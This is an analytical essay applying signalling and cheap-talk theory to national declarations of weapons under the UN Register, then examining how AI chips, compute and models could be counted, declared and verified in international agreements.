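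A declaration of this kind is cheap talk, a statement that nobody can check and that is as easy to make when false as when true. The neighbour has no reason to call it a lie. In this example it is more likely true than false, but the neighbour knew that before the declaration was made.

The result changes if a lie can come out later, for instance because a satellite photographs the other 200 tanks or an officer defects. Let g be what a government gains by lying, p the chance of exposure, and c what exposure costs it. Compared with honesty, a lie is worth on average

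g − p × c

so it stops paying when p × c is greater than g. If the gain is 10 and the cost is 40, p has to exceed 0.25. At 20 per cent the liar still comes out 2 ahead on average, and at 30 per cent it loses 2. (If exposure also wipes out the gain, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20.) Above the threshold, an arming government does better to admit to 500 tanks or file nothing. Only restrained governments then declare 300, and the neighbour can believe them.

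*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) considers several costs of lying, which include the risk of being checked later and penalized, the work of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying. In Kartik's model, a moderate cost doesn't produce honesty. Nearly everyone still distorts the truth a little, readers expect this and correct for it, and anyone who gave the true figure would look worse than they are. If foreign analysts routinely added a tenth to every declared total, they would conclude that a government truthfully declaring 300 tanks had 330.

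For weapons, p ranges from high for a new tank division to low for work inside a laboratory. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and that the secret came out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The cost, c, is also uncertain. The Register has no penalty for a false return, so c consists of embarrassment, lost trust and any response from neighbouring states.

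The longer a lie has to last, the more likely it is to be exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent a year, it is about 40 per cent over ten years and about 10 per cent over two. With the numbers above, only the shorter lie is worth the risk. Unverified returns are therefore least believable from a government that plans to attack soon. Such a government also has less to fear from exposure, since the attack will reveal its intentions anyway.

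### Partly shared interests

The two governments in the example had opposite reasons for wanting to be trusted, and the neighbour could not tell them apart. In many real cases a state wants its neighbour to underestimate its strength slightly but not badly, because a neighbour that thought it defenceless might attack. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an unverified declaration can then carry some information. The state can credibly declare a range that contains the true figure, but not the exact figure. The closer the two sides' interests, the narrower the ranges can be.

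*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) restates the formulas for the standard example, which can be applied to tanks. Suppose a state may have any number of tanks from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely. Its neighbour wants to prepare for the true number, but the state wants it to prepare for 50 fewer, a bias of one twentieth of the scale. The harm to each grows with the square of the gap between the number it wants the neighbour to prepare for and the number the neighbour does prepare for.

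In this case, a state can believably declare a range but not an exact figure, and there can be at most three ranges. If the neighbour believed exact figures, a state with 600 tanks would declare 550. The neighbour would learn to add 50, the state would then declare 500, and so on.

| True number of tanks | What the state says | What the neighbour prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–533 | "Few" | 267 |
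| 533–867 | "A medium number" | 700 |
| 867–1,000 | "Many" | 933 |

A state with 600 tanks would like its neighbour to prepare for 550. If it says "a medium number", the neighbour prepares for 700, which is 150 too many. If it says "few", the neighbour prepares for 267, which is 283 too few. The state therefore truthfully says "a medium number". A state with exactly 533 tanks would like the neighbour to prepare for 483. Both answers miss that by about 217, so the boundary between "few" and "a medium number" is at 533.

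Each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, here 200 tanks. This gives lengths of 533, 333 and 133 tanks. A fourth range is impossible because its length would be negative. "Few" covers more than half the scale because most states would like to give that answer. A bias of one hundredth of the scale allows seven ranges, while at a quarter or more the neighbour learns nothing from the declaration.

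Category totals only loosely resemble the coarse messages in this theory. A return listing "300 tanks" is exact about the number and vague about age, type and place. The model predicts the opposite, a rough answer on whatever the two sides care about most. Diplomats also settled in advance how much detail to ask for, based mainly on concerns about secrecy and paperwork. The theory is more useful as advice to readers, who should probably treat an unchecked "300" as "somewhere in the lower half". It is also consistent with NATO allies sharing far more with one another than rivals do, although allies also have less to fear from sharing.

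A state may understate its holdings to avoid an arms race, or overstate them to deter an invasion. If both motives are plausible, a reader may not know whether the declared total is too high or too low.

People in laboratory games tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, and so did eight AI language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested as senders. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias rather than a range, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true value. A defence ministry has much more at stake than the people or the models did, so these results are only weak evidence that governments also reveal more than the theory predicts.

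### Talk between two frightened governments

The models above have one sender and one reader, but in an arms race both sides talk and both can arm, which changes what a peaceful message means. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that would almost certainly both prefer that neither bought new weapons. Suppose 2 per cent of governments would arm whatever happened, and another 5 per cent would arm if they saw even a 2 per cent chance that the other side would. Then at least 7 per cent will arm, which is enough to alarm the next most nervous group. The fear can spread until every government arms, although most would have preferred that neither side did.

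Cheap talk can stop this. A simplified version has three kinds of government. A very tough one always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure the other side will, and a fairly tough one wants to do whatever the other side does. The fairly tough government most needs to know what the other side will do, so it sends a hostile message, which makes the other side more likely to arm but removes the doubt. The normal government sends a peaceful message. The very tough one does too, because it wants its opponent unarmed. If very tough governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

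Both the safest governments and the most dangerous therefore send the peaceful message. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples. In 1912 Britain tried, apparently sincerely, to head off a battleship race with Germany, and proposed a pause in building for 1913. Germany took a hard line and the race went on. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. British leaders knew they could not judge Hitler's real strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. These were promises about future ships, not declarations of existing ones, but a return to the Register that shows modest holdings has the same weakness. It can calm a neighbour that already thinks aggression unlikely, but should do little to reassure one that thinks it likely.

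### What silence means

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied a case in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose five states have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tanks. Each wants to look weakly armed, and each can either prove its number or say nothing. If all five stay silent, a reader assumes each has the average, 300. The states with 100 and 200 would look weaker by proving their numbers, so they do. The average of the other three is 400, so the state with 300 proves its number too, and then so does the state with 400. Only the state with 500 stays silent, and the reader can infer its number from its silence.

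Treating a missing return as an admission would not remove the Register's need for inspectors, because a return proves nothing. A state with 500 tanks can report 100 instead of staying silent. The argument also assumes that disclosure takes no effort, but some ministries lack the staff for it. And it assumes that readers notice a missing return and act on it, which governments seldom seem to do with the Register.

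Also, not every state wants to look weakly armed. A weak state may keep quiet to hide its weakness. Baliga and Sjöström argue in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that a small country can refuse inspections as a substitute for building weapons of mass destruction, since a larger enemy may hesitate to attack if it is unsure whether the country has them. Refusing doesn't always prevent an attack.

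Iraq is the clearest example of why secrecy should not be taken as proof of guilt. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the years before 2003, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, because Iraq had been good at hiding things.

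Failure to report to the Register is even weaker evidence, because about 60 per cent of the UN's members filed nothing in 2025. Suppose one government in ten is secretly building up its forces, and that 80 per cent of those governments file nothing, along with 60 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 governments, 62 would then file nothing, and 8 of those would be secretly arming. A missing report would raise the chance that a government is secretly arming from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent.

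### Costly signals

When a statement is too easy to fake, a government can send a costly signal instead, which is an action that a state with hostile plans would find too expensive or risky to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as a troop mobilisation, or they can tie their hands by making a commitment in front of a domestic audience that will punish them for breaking it.

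Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs a state money whatever happens and also improves its chances if war comes. Neither effect rules out bluffing, which is still sometimes worthwhile in Slantchev's model.

Mobilisation can make a threat believable, but a state that wants to reassure its neighbour has to do something closer to the opposite and accept a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Suppose any government gains 10 from being trusted. By pulling 200 tanks back from the border, a peaceful government loses 4, because its defence is slightly weaker, while a government planning an invasion loses 25, because the move wrecks its plan. Only the peaceful government will do it. If both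 governments lost 4, both would do it and the neighbour would learn nothing, so the difference between their losses matters more than the size of the losses.

Mikhail Gorbachev sent a signal of this kind in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed those divisions, and NATO could watch them leave. Laboratory evidence also gives Kydd some support. In the experiment reported in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), people played the game, and costly signals had strong effects in the direction Kydd predicted.

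*Costly Concealment* (2022) argues that reassurances can be believable even when they require little sacrifice. A government that plans aggression while appearing friendly has to restrict what its officials tell one another, and officials who can't consult one another make mistakes that weaken the plan. So where secrets are hard to keep, the absence of hostile signs is some evidence of peaceful intentions. The argument applies quite well to a false return in a country where parliament, auditors and journalists all see parts of the military budget, but poorly where three people in a ministry can invent a number and nobody else knows the real one.

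### Transparency and security

A state could make its declaration believable by letting others check it, but the checking may help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason why arms control is so rare. In their model one state may secretly arm and another tries to find out. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the first state keeps to an agreement if

chance that cheating becomes known × value of the agreement ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming

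Cheating becomes known if the new weapons work, which everyone notices, or if monitoring catches the attempt first. If an attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and monitoring catches 20 per cent of the rest, the chance that cheating becomes known is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to the state and arming would bring it a net gain of 10. The chance then has to reach 0.5 to deter cheating, so monitoring has to catch about 44 per cent of the attempts that don't succeed.

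The state could reach that level by admitting inspectors, but they would also see how the base is guarded and how many of the aircraft can fly. Suppose that once monitoring can catch 60 per cent, the other side knows so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. Any level between 44 and 60 per cent then suits both sides. If the other side would already rather attack at 30 per cent, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

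Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between verification and secrecy to be milder where the press is free and civilian companies own the inspected sites, because inspections would reveal fewer secrets.

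They note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure does not show how much of this arming better monitoring could have prevented, and a government that wants more weapons can also use secrecy as an excuse. The Iraqi case is more persuasive, because Iraq suffered terribly for refusing to prove something that was true.

Coe and Vaynman treat voluntary reports as a mild form of transparency that can also let readers infer things the government did not mean to disclose. A national total adds little transparency and little risk, which is probably why so many governments have been willing to publish one.

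### Does filing a return cost anything?

A category total and the Vienna Document's unit data do very differently as costly signals.

| Possible cost | National total by category | Unit-level data with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Effort in advance | Hours or days of an official's time, whether the figures are true or false | More, but still tiny beside a defence budget |
| Punishment at home for a false figure | Possible, if parliament or the press reads the return | Unlikely, because the data are not public |
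| Military risk | Very little | Real, since an enemy learns where the brigades are |
| Risk that others expose a lie | Depends on satellites, spies and trading partners | Higher, since inspectors know where to look |

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, names commitment and costly signalling as two of the main ways international institutions might influence states. The effort of filing is a sunk cost, but filing is as easy for a government that is arming as for one that is showing restraint. Filing also does little to tie a government's hands, because joining the Register's annual round doesn't commit it to anything, even to filing again the next year. Unit data are a better signal because a state expecting war has a strong reason to withhold them, though so does a state that fears invasion.

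### The case for filing anyway

These models concentrate on enemies, but most pairs of neighbours are not planning to attack each other. Where their interests coincide, an unverified declaration can be completely informative. If a rumour spreads that a country has bought 400 tanks and its return lists 40, a friendly neighbour can stop worrying. The two-type example also assumed that the neighbour already knew the possible numbers. A small foreign ministry without satellites or analysts may not know them, and an honest figure gives it a starting estimate.

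A return also leaves a record that someone can later contradict. If a government signs a return for 300 tanks and a photograph reveals 200 more, it has lied to every other member of the UN. Without a return, it could say that nobody had asked. The return does little to raise p, the chance of exposure, which depends on outside sources, but it can raise c, the harm to the government if it is exposed. In the earlier example, raising c from 40 to 50 would lower the chance of exposure needed to deter lying from 25 to 20 per cent.

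A long record is more believable than a single return. Suppose a false return has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed each year. After ten years without a contradiction, the neighbour that began 60 per cent confident in the declarations should be about 71 per cent confident. Much of that gain comes from people who looked for extra tanks and found none, but they needed a declared figure to compare with what they saw.

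The habit of filing helps too. A ministry that files every year has an office that collects the figures and could supply more detail if relations improved. SIPRI also says that states use Register data when they consult each other, to avoid exaggerating threats. But states can stop filing, as the Register's decline up to 2021 showed.

The best argument for published returns may be that they help hold governments accountable at home. Members of parliament and journalists can compare the official number with the budget and with what ministers have told them. In Global Issues' *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014), the arms trade researcher Paul Holtom said that "transparency on its own is insufficient for addressing conflict" and needs to come with responsibility and accountability. But parliaments and newspapers are strongest in countries that already publish most of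 this information.

### Do such measures reduce conflict?

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says that confidence-building measures help to prevent conflict, but the evidence for this is better for strong measures than for declarations. *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) estimates the risk over time that fighting will resume after a war between states. After allowing for factors such as the decisiveness of the victory and the cost of the war, it finds that peace lasts longer under stronger agreements, and it singles out demilitarised zones, guarantees by outside powers, peacekeepers, and joint commissions that settle disputes. Unlike a declaration, which only supplies a number, these measures move armies apart or bring in somebody else.

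*Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, describes a University of Tübingen dataset of 303 agreements and organisations from 1945 to 2006 that linked states in 125 rivalries. It ranks each on a five-point scale of expected effectiveness. A single exchange of information is at the bottom, regular exchanges are in the middle, verified limits are fourth, and shared defence or foreign policy is at the top. The ranking assumes that signals requiring greater sacrifice build more confidence, so it is not evidence that information exchanges do little. The dataset also leaves out arrangements without a treaty or founding document, which makes it a poor guide to a voluntary system like the Register.

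Europe's experience is mixed. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024), a history of the Cold War measures that led to the Vienna Document, finds that military exercises remained a point of conflict despite rules meant to make them less alarming. The disputes might have been worse without those rules, but the Vienna Document did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Governments on good terms are more likely to exchange information, so comparing countries that report with countries that don't would not show whether reporting itself has an effect. A better test would use governments that began reporting for reasons unrelated to their relations with neighbours. The tick box that lets Arms Trade Treaty reports double as Register returns may have created some of these cases, since an official can tick it without considering the country's neighbours. Wars between states are too rare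 to show an effect in a few years, but researchers could check whether those neighbours' arms purchases changed.

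## What can be counted in AI

When a government declares 300 tanks, both it and its neighbour know roughly what the figure means, even if the neighbour doesn't believe it. A tank is a distinct object, so two officers who walk through the same garrison should get the same count. It has a known use. Building one takes months, so last month's count is still nearly right. It is in one place at a time and belongs to one army, which keeps records of it. AI chips have some of these properties, and compute and models have fewer.

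| Property | Tank | AI chip | Compute | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct object | Yes | Yes | No, it is a rate or a sum | No, it is a file |
| Known use | Fighting | Any AI work | Any AI work | Depends on who runs it |
| Slow to build | Yes | Yes | Slow to build, quick to rent | Slow to train, quick to copy |
| In one place | Yes | Usually | Customers can use it from abroad | Can be in many places at once |
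| One owner | The army | Usually a company | Owner and user often differ | The developer, until the file gets out |

### Four ways to count chips

A state could declare how many AI chips it has, how many operations per second they can perform, how much electricity they use, or how many sites they occupy.

The number of chips is the easiest figure to collect, but a new chip can do several times as much work as an old one. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The method divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The figures for Huawei and Amazon in the table below are based on estimates in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

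| 100,000 chips of this kind | Maker | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 32,000 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 35,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 67,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 77,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 100,000 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 230,000 |

The computing power of a declared total of 100,000 chips could therefore vary sevenfold, depending on the chips. If a country replaces 300,000 A100s with 200,000 TPUv7s, its chip count falls by a third while its computing power rises almost fivefold. A smaller mismatch occurred in 2026, when shipments of Google's chips by its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters but the computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

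Declaring operations per second solves this, but governments would have to agree on the speed of each chip. Published ratings for versions of the Ascend 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. A rating also leaves out things that matter in practice, including memory and software, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The right measure depends on what the chips are used for, much as the right rate for converting yuan into dollars depends on what the money buys. Epoch AI found that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold. The second figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

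Electric power has the advantage of already being metered. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about 17-fold over the same period, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Converting 1.9 gigawatts at the 2023 rate of computing power per watt would give about 980,000 H100-equivalents, rather than the estimated 1.74 million.

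The mix of chips matters even within a single year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a round-number example in which an installed H100 needs 1,500 watts and an A100 needs 1,000. At those rates, 100 megawatts can run 67,000 H100s or 100,000 A100s, but the A100s together have less than half the computing power. Governments would also have to say whether they mean the power drawn by the chips or by the whole data centre, which is roughly twice as much.

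Sites are the easiest of the four to see from above, but the least useful to count. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, but a count of sites would not have changed. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, but each would add one to a national total. Distributed training, which splits one training run among several data centres, makes the number of sites even less informative. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings.

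### A training run or millions of customers

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. This is about the speed of an H100 when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they reach 40 per cent of their top speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips can perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

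That is enough to train a very large model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and these chips could do that many in about 145 days.

The chips could instead spend the 90 days answering questions. A model that uses 100 billion of its numbers for each word or part of a word needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce it. At the same 40 per cent of their capacity, the chips could produce about 17 billion answers a day, each 1,000 words or parts of words long. Chips are usually less busy serving customers than training models, but even at 10 per cent they could produce more than 4 billion answers a day.

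The declaration would be the same in both cases, and also if 1,000 universities had 100 chips each. To judge whether the country could train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a neighbour would need to know how fast data can move between the chips. Training needs much faster connections than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. This group could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run.

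The result also depends on the assumptions. If the chips run at 20 per cent of top speed, the 90-day total is half as large. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, the total could be twice as large. A reader with an accurate count of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of four about the size of the training run those chips allow.

### Owner, host and user

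An army usually owns, keeps and uses its tanks, but a chip's owner, data centre and user can be in three different countries. Suppose a company from Arden owns 100,000 chips, keeps them in a data centre in Borland and rents them to a developer in Calder. If Arden declares the chips its companies own, Borland declares those on its territory and Calder declares those its developers use, the declared total is 300,000. If Arden declares only chips on its territory, and Borland and Calder declare only chips owned by their companies, no country declares any of them.

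Some leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, normally rent hardware and own very little of what they use. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. A developer can also move its computing to another country without moving any chips, by signing a contract with another cloud company.

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 15 per cent, partly because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 15 per cent, but only for the large machines in its dataset. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points on Epoch AI's central estimate, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A third estimate,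 based on customs records and domestic production, puts about 10 per cent of the compute added since 2022 in China. A Chinese government that wanted to look weaker or stronger could defend any of these figures.

Even purchased chips can be hard to assign to a country. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so by that measure the stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. Whether China should declare these chips depends on whether the rule counts chips when they are bought, when they reach the mainland or when they are installed.

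World totals also depend on whether one counts chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. The difference is about as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using combined.

### Civil and military use

The Register can mostly ignore civilian use because it covers weapons such as attack helicopters, which civilians rarely use. AI chips have both civilian and military uses. If states declared only the chips their armed forces own, a country whose air force rents all its computing power from a cloud company could truthfully declare none. If they declared every chip in the country, the total would not show how many the military was using. For example, if a defence ministry went from using 20,000 of a country's million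 chips to using 200,000 in the month before a war, the declared total would still be a million.

Governments could try to declare use instead of ownership, such as the hours of computing that their armed forces bought. That figure would be informative if true, but to check it, other states would have to find out what ran on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the central task as identifying the models, data and code involved, all of which companies and armies guard closely. A ministry could also use an ordinary commercial model for war planning, so other states might learn nothing from the model's name.

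### Why compute may be easier to estimate than weapons

These problems concern what a total means, not how to estimate it. Outsiders may be able to estimate the total better for compute than for many weapons.

Five companies tracked by Epoch AI (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. Four are listed American companies that have to publish their revenue, and Nvidia has also disclosed how many chips of its two main recent generations it shipped. Few missile factories publish comparable figures. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute.

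Old hardware matters less in a count of AI computing power than in a count of tanks. Borland's tanks from the 1960s still count as tanks, and an analyst has to find out how many are rusting in storage. But Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If annual sales grow at that rate, the last two years account for about 84 per cent of all the capacity ever sold, so an analyst can work out most of the stock from recent sales.

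Large data centres are also hard to hide. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York state. Amazon does not publish how many Trainium2 chips it has, but You and colleagues used satellite data and company statements to estimate that two sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about 1.3 million. They inferred a total of 2 to 3 million from evidence that these sites held roughly half of the chips.

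Customs records allow the same kind of check as the Register, where a sale should appear in both countries' returns. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found this mismatch without either government disclosing anything about smuggling.

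The resulting estimates include error ranges, unlike SIPRI's military spending figures. The ranges below should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Estimate for the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own chips | Almost 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Used by Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
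| Used by Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Used by Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| Used by SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Huawei chips made in 2025 | 0.53 million | 0.45–0.62 million |
| Smuggled into China, all years | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.6 million |

The uncertainty is small enough for many purposes, but outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has more accurately than how many one part of it uses. For example, estimates for Google DeepMind are less certain than estimates for Google as a whole, because Google doesn't reveal how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

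The method works less well for China. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would produce about 800,000 chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. You et al. suspect that the lower figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If it covers all of Huawei's chips, the true number lies far outside the range in the table. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China's infrastructure is so opaque.

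Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) builds its estimate from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. The total depends on how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent and says the evidence doesn't show which is right.

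Epoch AI's estimate shares some of its method with two earlier ones, so they are not fully independent support for it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the model. The size of the difference between estimates also depends on the unit. For 2024 and 2025 together, Epoch AI's estimate is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 per cent higher in H100-equivalents, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were new models.

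The opposing case holds for large totals, at least in open economies. A national figure from the United States would add little to what analysts already know. One from China could add a lot, though outsiders would have trouble testing it. The case is much weaker for hidden projects, because the range for OpenAI alone is more than 900,000 H100-equivalents wide, as much computing power as nine clusters like the one in the training example.

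### Models have no natural unit

Suppose a company trains a large model from scratch and saves 50 versions during training, the last of which is the finished model. It then fine-tunes that model, training it a little further on new examples, to make 20 specialized versions for customers. It also makes two smaller models by distillation, training them on the large model's answers. Finally, it runs 10,000 copies of the large model to serve the public.

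| What the company counts | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Large models trained from scratch | 1 |
| The large model and the two distilled ones | 3 |
| Every different set of numbers it has stored | 72 |
| Copies running for the public | 10,000 |

Each answer is defensible but a poor guide to what the company can do. Ten thousand copies of one model can do far more work in a day than one copy, but they all contain the same knowledge. A fine-tuned version may be almost identical to the original, or it may be the only one that is good at breaking into computer networks. The developer may have needed only a few chips to make it.

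Copying is the biggest obstacle to reporting models the way states report weapons. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a link that carries 10 gigabits a second can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Because the sender still has the original, the yearly bookkeeping that works for tanks fails for models.

Distillation also makes it harder to say who made a model. If a developer in Calder trains a small model on answers bought from a large model in Arden, Calder gains a new model without any export from Arden that customs officers could see. Training the small model may take very little compute, although its abilities depend partly on the huge training run in Arden.

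A state could instead describe each model by the compute that went into it, but that information is often missing even for public models. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, looked for the training hardware of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Their report, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, found that this hardware was rarely disclosed. A government could require its own companies to provide the information, but other governments could seldom work it out from the model file.

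### Which event should make a model reportable

AI models go through fewer clear stages of development than fighter aircraft, and much faster. A fighter is prototyped, ordered under contract and delivered, and any of these steps can trigger a report.

Counting a model from the start of training would give other states the most warning. With the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, they could have about three months before the model was finished. But the developer would be reporting only what it intended to train. It might stop after a week because the method didn't work, or decide halfway through to train for twice as long. It could also start with a run too small to report and extend it later.

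A developer knows how many operations it used once training ends, but the end is hard to date because developers keep training after the main run. They spend further weeks or months teaching the model to reason, use tools and refuse dangerous requests, and they may update it again after customers have it. A developer that wanted to delay a report could say that it had not finished.

Release is the easiest trigger to check, because customers can see the model, but it is also the least useful, because the declaration repeats what the company has already announced. If a company kept its strongest model for its own staff, the company would never have to declare it, much as the Register leaves out a stealth aircraft that no one has exported.

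That makes internal use the best of the four, at least for judging what a country can do. A model starts to matter when a company's engineers use it to write code or design the next model, or when an intelligence agency uses it to search for weaknesses in foreign networks. But outsiders see nothing on the day this use begins. The rule would also need a definition of "use" that distinguishes testing a model from working with it, and an employee trying it for an afternoon could be doing both.

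An annual return would be slow, whatever the trigger. Under the Register's timetable, a model that entered internal use in April 2027 would appear in a return due on 31 May 2028. Its developer might have replaced it more than once by then.

### How a fixed compute threshold ages

A government that can't count every model might report only those trained with more than a fixed number of operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions typical limits of 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The cluster of 100,000 chips is exactly at the cluster limit, and a training run on it would pass the training limit in less than three days.

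Limits like these become outdated in two ways. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a limit that once covered only the largest training runs soon covers routine ones. Developers also learn to get the same results with less compute, so systems that the limit was meant to cover fall below it.

The price of running AI gives an idea of how fast the technology is changing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about 40 cents per thousand.

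This is a price for using a finished model, so it can't be applied directly to training. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition for customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The table shows how many of the example's chips a developer would need for 90 days to match a model trained on 100,000 of them in 2026, if the compute needed for training fell at each of three rates.

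| Yearly fall | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 100,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 5-fold | 100,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 13-fold | 100,000 | 7,700 | 590 | 46 |

The rate in the bottom row may be too fast for training, but even the rate in the top row would make a fixed limit ineffective within a few years. Baker and colleagues design their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If the computing power needed fell 13-fold each year, a developer could match the 2026 model with fewer than a thousand chips by 2028.

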